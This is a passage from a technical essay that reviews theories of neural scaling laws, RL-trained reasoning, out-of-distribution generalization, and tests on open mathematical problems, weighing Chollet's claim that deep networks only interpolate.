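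Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived α from geometry. Suppose a network has to approximate a smooth function on a d-dimensional surface and uses its weights to cut the surface into about N small cubes with sides of length s. Halving s takes 2^d times as many cubes, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d). Inside each cube, a relu network fits a straight piece, whose error is proportional to s². The usual loss functions grow with the square of a small error, which gives

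loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(d/4) times as many weights, which is 32 times as many for d = 20 and 1,024 for d = 40. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied similar reasoning to data. With D training examples, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data is also proportional to 1/d.

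This is more or less P2 and P5 in mathematical form, and it works very well on artificial tasks. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate a "teacher" network with random weights. They controlled d by varying the number of inputs the teacher used from 2 to 19. The dimension they measured inside the students was almost exactly 4/α, as predicted.

The evidence for this prediction is weaker on image datasets. It held quite well for small networks on CIFAR-10, but the losses on MNIST and SVHN followed a power law less clearly. Bahri and colleagues found no clear relationship between the exponent and the dimension for two kinds of image network on standard datasets. They also found that merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it a lot. This fits the idea that these networks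 mainly learn the surface on which the images lie, whatever the labels.

For language, Sharma and Kaplan compared two estimates of the dimension d. Setting 4/d equal to 0.076, a published exponent for GPT-type models, gives a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 inside GPT-2. Their theory allows this difference because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and a network can learn an unusually simple function faster. At a dimension of 90, that limit is 0.044, so the theory did not predict the actual exponent.

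Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, made weaker assumptions about how smooth the function is. Their exponents are 2/(2 + d) for data and 2/d for model size. They trained language models on web text, database code and simple stories, and predicted the data exponents to within 0.02, but their predictions for model size were less accurate.

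The agreement on data is looser than it appears. The measured exponents all lay between 0.10 and 0.15, and an exponent of 0.12 with an error of 0.02 is consistent with any dimension from about 12 to 18. Havrilla and Liao estimated that text has between about 13 and 20 dimensions, far below the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan measured. Both pairs considered their results compatible with the manifold theory.

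The exponents are also uncertain. No model can predict every next word, so the loss approaches a floor above zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out that leaving this floor out of the fit can make an exponent less than half its proper value. Published exponents for language model size include 0.076 and 0.34. Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives 53 dimensions for the first and about 12 for the second.

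### Other explanations of the same curve

Better agreement would still not show that networks interpolate, because quite different ways of learning also produce power laws. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, lists at least three explanations for these power laws, including the manifold explanation.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Common skills reduce the loss most, so the network learns them first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1). After the network has learned n skills, the remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones, and adding these up gives

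remaining loss ∝ n^(−α)

If α is 0.4, learning 32 times as many skills cuts this loss to a quarter. A larger network can learn more skills, so its loss falls smoothly with size even though it learns each skill suddenly.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" (Michaud et al., 2023) describes networks trained on 500 parity tasks. Each input contained a marker for the task and 100 binary digits, and the answer depended on whether three digits specific to that task contained an odd or even number of 1s. Nearby examples don't help with such tasks. As network size increased, individual tasks went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, but the average loss over all the tasks followed a power law.

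The evidence from language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues found that models suddenly became able to predict some words at a certain size, but improved gradually on most words. They suggest that each word in the gradual group depends on many skills. That may be right, but it makes their theory hard to refute, as is the claim that networks interpolate between stored programs. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts exponents for model size well but usually underestimates those for training steps.

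The theory of discrete skills and Havrilla and Liao's theory of smooth surfaces even predict the same relationship between the two exponents:

data exponent = size exponent / (size exponent + 1)

For the two published size exponents, 0.076 and 0.34, this gives data exponents of 0.07 and 0.25, compared with measured values of 0.095 and 0.28. The match supports both theories equally, however good one considers it.

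Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent without using a manifold at all. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and a model needs enough data to tell such a weak relationship from chance. If the strength of the relationship falls with distance n as n^(−β), and chance variation falls with the number of training tokens P as P^(−1/2), then the model can use context up to a distance of about

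n = P^(1/(2β))

Longer context makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), where n is the context length. The length of context a model can use grows with the amount of training data, P, as P^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, for example, a hundred times more data would let the model use ten times more context. The remaining uncertainty therefore falls with data as P^(−γ/(2β)).

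The formula closely matched the losses of small Transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained models, so the formula is not completely independent of those losses. It also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel machines with a fixed measure of similarity. If they are right, the scaling of language models is evidence against the crudest form of P2, in which a network simply compares new text with its training text.

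Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law in a task with hardly any structure. They linked about 8,000 points at random and trained small Transformers to predict a random walk along the links. The best a model can do is learn a table of which points are linked. A program that counts the observed steps also improves as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 1.

| Explanation | What more data provides | Data exponent |
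|---|---|---|
| Smooth surface (Havrilla and Liao) | Closer examples | 2/(2 + d) |
| Discrete skills (Michaud and colleagues) | Enough examples of rarer skills | α/(α + 1) |
| Longer context (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Relationships between more distant words | γ/(2β) |
| Counting (Barkeshli and colleagues) | Better estimates of each probability | 1 |

A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with P5, with the gradual accumulation of exact rules, and with filling in a table. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet raises a different objection to scaling laws, that the benchmarks behind them are effectively memorization tests. This is not quite accurate, because the laws usually describe the loss on text the model has not seen. But that text normally comes from the same source as the training data, so the laws do not show how well the model handles data from other sources.

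### Wider coverage

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared image models on test data from the same source as their training data and on data from a different source, such as new photographs or satellite images. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were also more accurate on the new data, and the relationship was strong enough to predict one accuracy from the other. This held across architectures, training times and amounts of training data.

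This counts against a simple version of P5, in which scale improves performance only on familiar data. A weaker version could still be true, because if training on more data moves a model along the same line as every other improvement, it brings no special ability to handle unfamiliar inputs. The relationship is also not universal. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted pictures and for images of tissue. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) showed that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

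CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, seemed to depart from the line. It handled sketches and other unusual versions of ImageNet classes much better than networks trained only on ImageNet. One possible explanation was that its training data contained images very similar to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed such images from a similar public collection and trained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall.

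Near-duplicates were therefore not the main explanation. But the training data still contained plenty of sketches, and a sketch of a dog can help a network recognise a very different sketch of a cat. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan and another group of colleagues, separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. Models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions. The researchers concluded that training on data from the whole internet creates an illusion of generalization to new styles.

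Together, these experiments support P3 if we measure distance from a familiar style, but not if we measure it from the most similar single picture.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence on coverage in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in the training data of models such as CLIP. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that count. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about ten more. The pattern persisted when they controlled for similarity between training and test images.

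At that rate, a model would need impractical amounts of data to learn rare concepts, unless it can build them out of common ones. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) tested this with images of objects that never occurred together in the training data. How often CLIP had seen each object separately predicted how well it did on these images. The training data's coverage of individual objects mattered, but the data did not have to include every combination.

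The geometric theory allows for this. Sharma and Kaplan trained student networks to imitate a teacher network with nine inputs, whose output was the sum of three separate functions of three inputs each. The students' loss fell roughly as the theory predicts for three dimensions, where halving the loss takes about 1.7 times as many weights. For nine dimensions, it would take about 4.8 times as many. The students had apparently learned the three functions separately. A fitted curve can therefore handle far more combinations than it has seen, provided the problem separates into parts and the network finds them.

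### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Developers also train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't depend on examples of good answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method may teach the model new abilities, or it may only make the model choose more reliably among those it already had.

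Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues found that models did better after reinforcement learning when given a single attempt at each problem, but that the original models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. They concluded that the training had made the models more efficient but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

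The formula shows how this can happen. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 60% helps a lot on a single attempt, but at k = 256 it only raises the chance from 92% to nearly 100%. If the same training reduces small chances on a few other problems to zero, the original model solves more problems on average at k = 256.

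But some of the original model's successes may be lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right. By that measure, the models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the original models at every number of attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

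Saying that an ability was "already there" also means little without a limit on k, the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training raises the figure to 90% per step, the model will succeed about 59% of the time. Tests of the original model would probably have missed the ability, even though the model could sometimes do each step.

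In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps. Their model first learned invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time. Reinforcement learning on pairs of these operations then enabled it to apply new pairs, and sequences longer than any it had trained on. Ordinary training on worked answers to the same problems did not have this effect.

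That result contradicts Chollet's claim in *Deep Learning with Python* that language models are entirely incapable of composing functions. It also changes how to read the letter experiment of Zhao and colleagues, in which models that had practised two operations could not apply one of them twice. Both experiments used fitted networks, but the training differed. The experiment that contradicts Chollet rewarded a correct result without prescribing the text that led to it.

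Other kinds of novelty are harder for models. *OMEGA* (2025), by Sun, Hu and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of generalization in mathematics. Exploratory problems are larger versions of a familiar type, compositional problems combine skills that the model learned separately, and transformative problems require an unfamiliar strategy.

Counting rectangles illustrates the last kind. To find how many rectangles have all four corners at corners of a regular octagon, one can check all 70 ways of choosing four corners. For a regular polygon with 100 sides, there are nearly four million ways. But the diagonals of each rectangle pass through the centre, so choosing a rectangle amounts to choosing two diameters that join opposite corners of the polygon. An octagon has four such diameters and therefore 6 rectangles, and the larger polygon has 50 diameters and 1,225 rectangles. Someone who had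 only practised checking corners would have to abandon that method to see this.

Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly improved models on exploratory problems, but helped much less with compositional ones and hardly at all with transformative ones. This is close to what P5 predicts, though the experiments used fairly small open models and much less training than the largest companies can run. The reward also limits the gains, because training can't reinforce a better strategy if none of the model's attempts uses it.

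### Problems without a known answer

An open problem is the hardest test of this kind, because the answer cannot be in the training data if nobody has found it. But confirming that nobody has found it takes care. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done something useful, but it had retrieved solutions from the published literature rather than solving the problems itself.

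Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported a more systematic test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. In the run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them. Those solutions refute the claim that such a system can never go beyond known answers, though a 3% success rate is far from dependable.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians cannot referee hundreds of papers in a few days, so as of early October those results are unconfirmed.

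A Lean proof removes most doubt about the logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and worth having. The count of 722 manuscripts also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Epoch's test is smaller but tells us more about reliability because its results include the failures.

Many of these new proofs probably only recombine known techniques, as a sceptic can point out, but the same is true of most human mathematics. Chollet himself makes recombination central to intelligence. Under his kaleidoscope hypothesis, everything people experience consists of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning" in endless combinations. He describes intelligence as extracting these atoms from experience and recombining them on the fly to deal with a new situation, and he says deep learning models lack the ability to recombine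 them this way. If a system finds a proof by combining known techniques in a new way, it has done what Chollet says such models cannot do.

Another reply is that the system only searches, and that its success comes from the checker. With a checker to discard failed attempts, a model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still produce a correct proof. But the checker doesn't generate the attempts. If each step of a proof allows 50 plausible moves, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences of 20 steps, far too many to test. The network has to make good guesses about problems that nobody has solved, even if most of its guesses are wrong.

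Chollet expected a similar division of labour. He wrote that deep learning could guide a search by suggesting which programs to try, because the space of useful programs may "look a lot like a continuous manifold". On that view, the network interpolates and the search provides the rigour, so the combination can count as reasoning whether or not the network alone does.

### Chollet's prediction about programming

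Chollet's 2017 argument implied a falsifiable prediction that no amount of data would teach a deep learning model to program. He adds in his Keras Blog essay that such models have great trouble learning even to sort a list.

Four years later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) described Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on public code. Chen and colleagues gave it 164 short descriptions of programming tasks and ran its programs to see whether they worked. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks on its first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Writing one function is much easier than writing the whole codebase that Chollet had in mind. But Codex was the kind of model he was discussing, because it had fixed weights and wrote no long chain of thought. It differed from GPT-3 mainly in having been trained on more data of the right kind.

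Current systems do much more. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its own software in May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own and does not show how much of the design and correction engineers did. Even so, Chollet's prediction about programming has failed as he worded it.

His later reply, in *Deep Learning with Python*, is that the systems have changed and now search or adapt while they work on a problem. The 2024 ARC-AGI scores support this reply. Evidence from programming supports it less, because Codex came before the change. The reply fits modern coding systems better, since they run their programs, read the error messages and try again.

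The reply also makes his argument much weaker, because companies now use search or extended reasoning when they apply their strongest models to difficult problems. P5 may be true of a network on its own but imply little about what a network can do with search or extended reasoning.

### What "only interpolation" would rule out

The interpolation claim can be refuted only under some definitions of distance. If distance means the number of pixels or digits by which an input differs from the training data, the claim is already false, because the recurrent models that learned to add five-digit numbers also added 1,000-digit ones. But no result could refute the claim if distance is measured in whatever space makes the network's successes look close to its training data.

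A useful version of P5 has to specify in advance which cases are far away. Researchers could then test it by keeping the training data fixed and changing only the size of the model. They would leave out every example of some combination or pose, train increasingly large models, and test each one on the missing cases. P5 predicts that the larger models will keep failing. If their errors on the missing cases fell to zero, the kind of generalization would have changed without any change in coverage.

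Existing experiments of this sort mostly support P5 on model size. Zhao and colleagues' models failed on new combinations of letter operations even with 3 billion weights. More varied training had a larger effect. Goddard and colleagues' small Transformers switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions once they had seen enough different ones. This contradicts P5's claim that more data only means denser sampling, because the new data changed which rule the network learned.

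The same experiment on a leading model would require control over its training data, which only the company that trains it has. Testing on open problems partly avoids this difficulty, because there is no existing solution to train on. But a correct solution shows only that the final answer was new, not how closely its parts resembled the training data.
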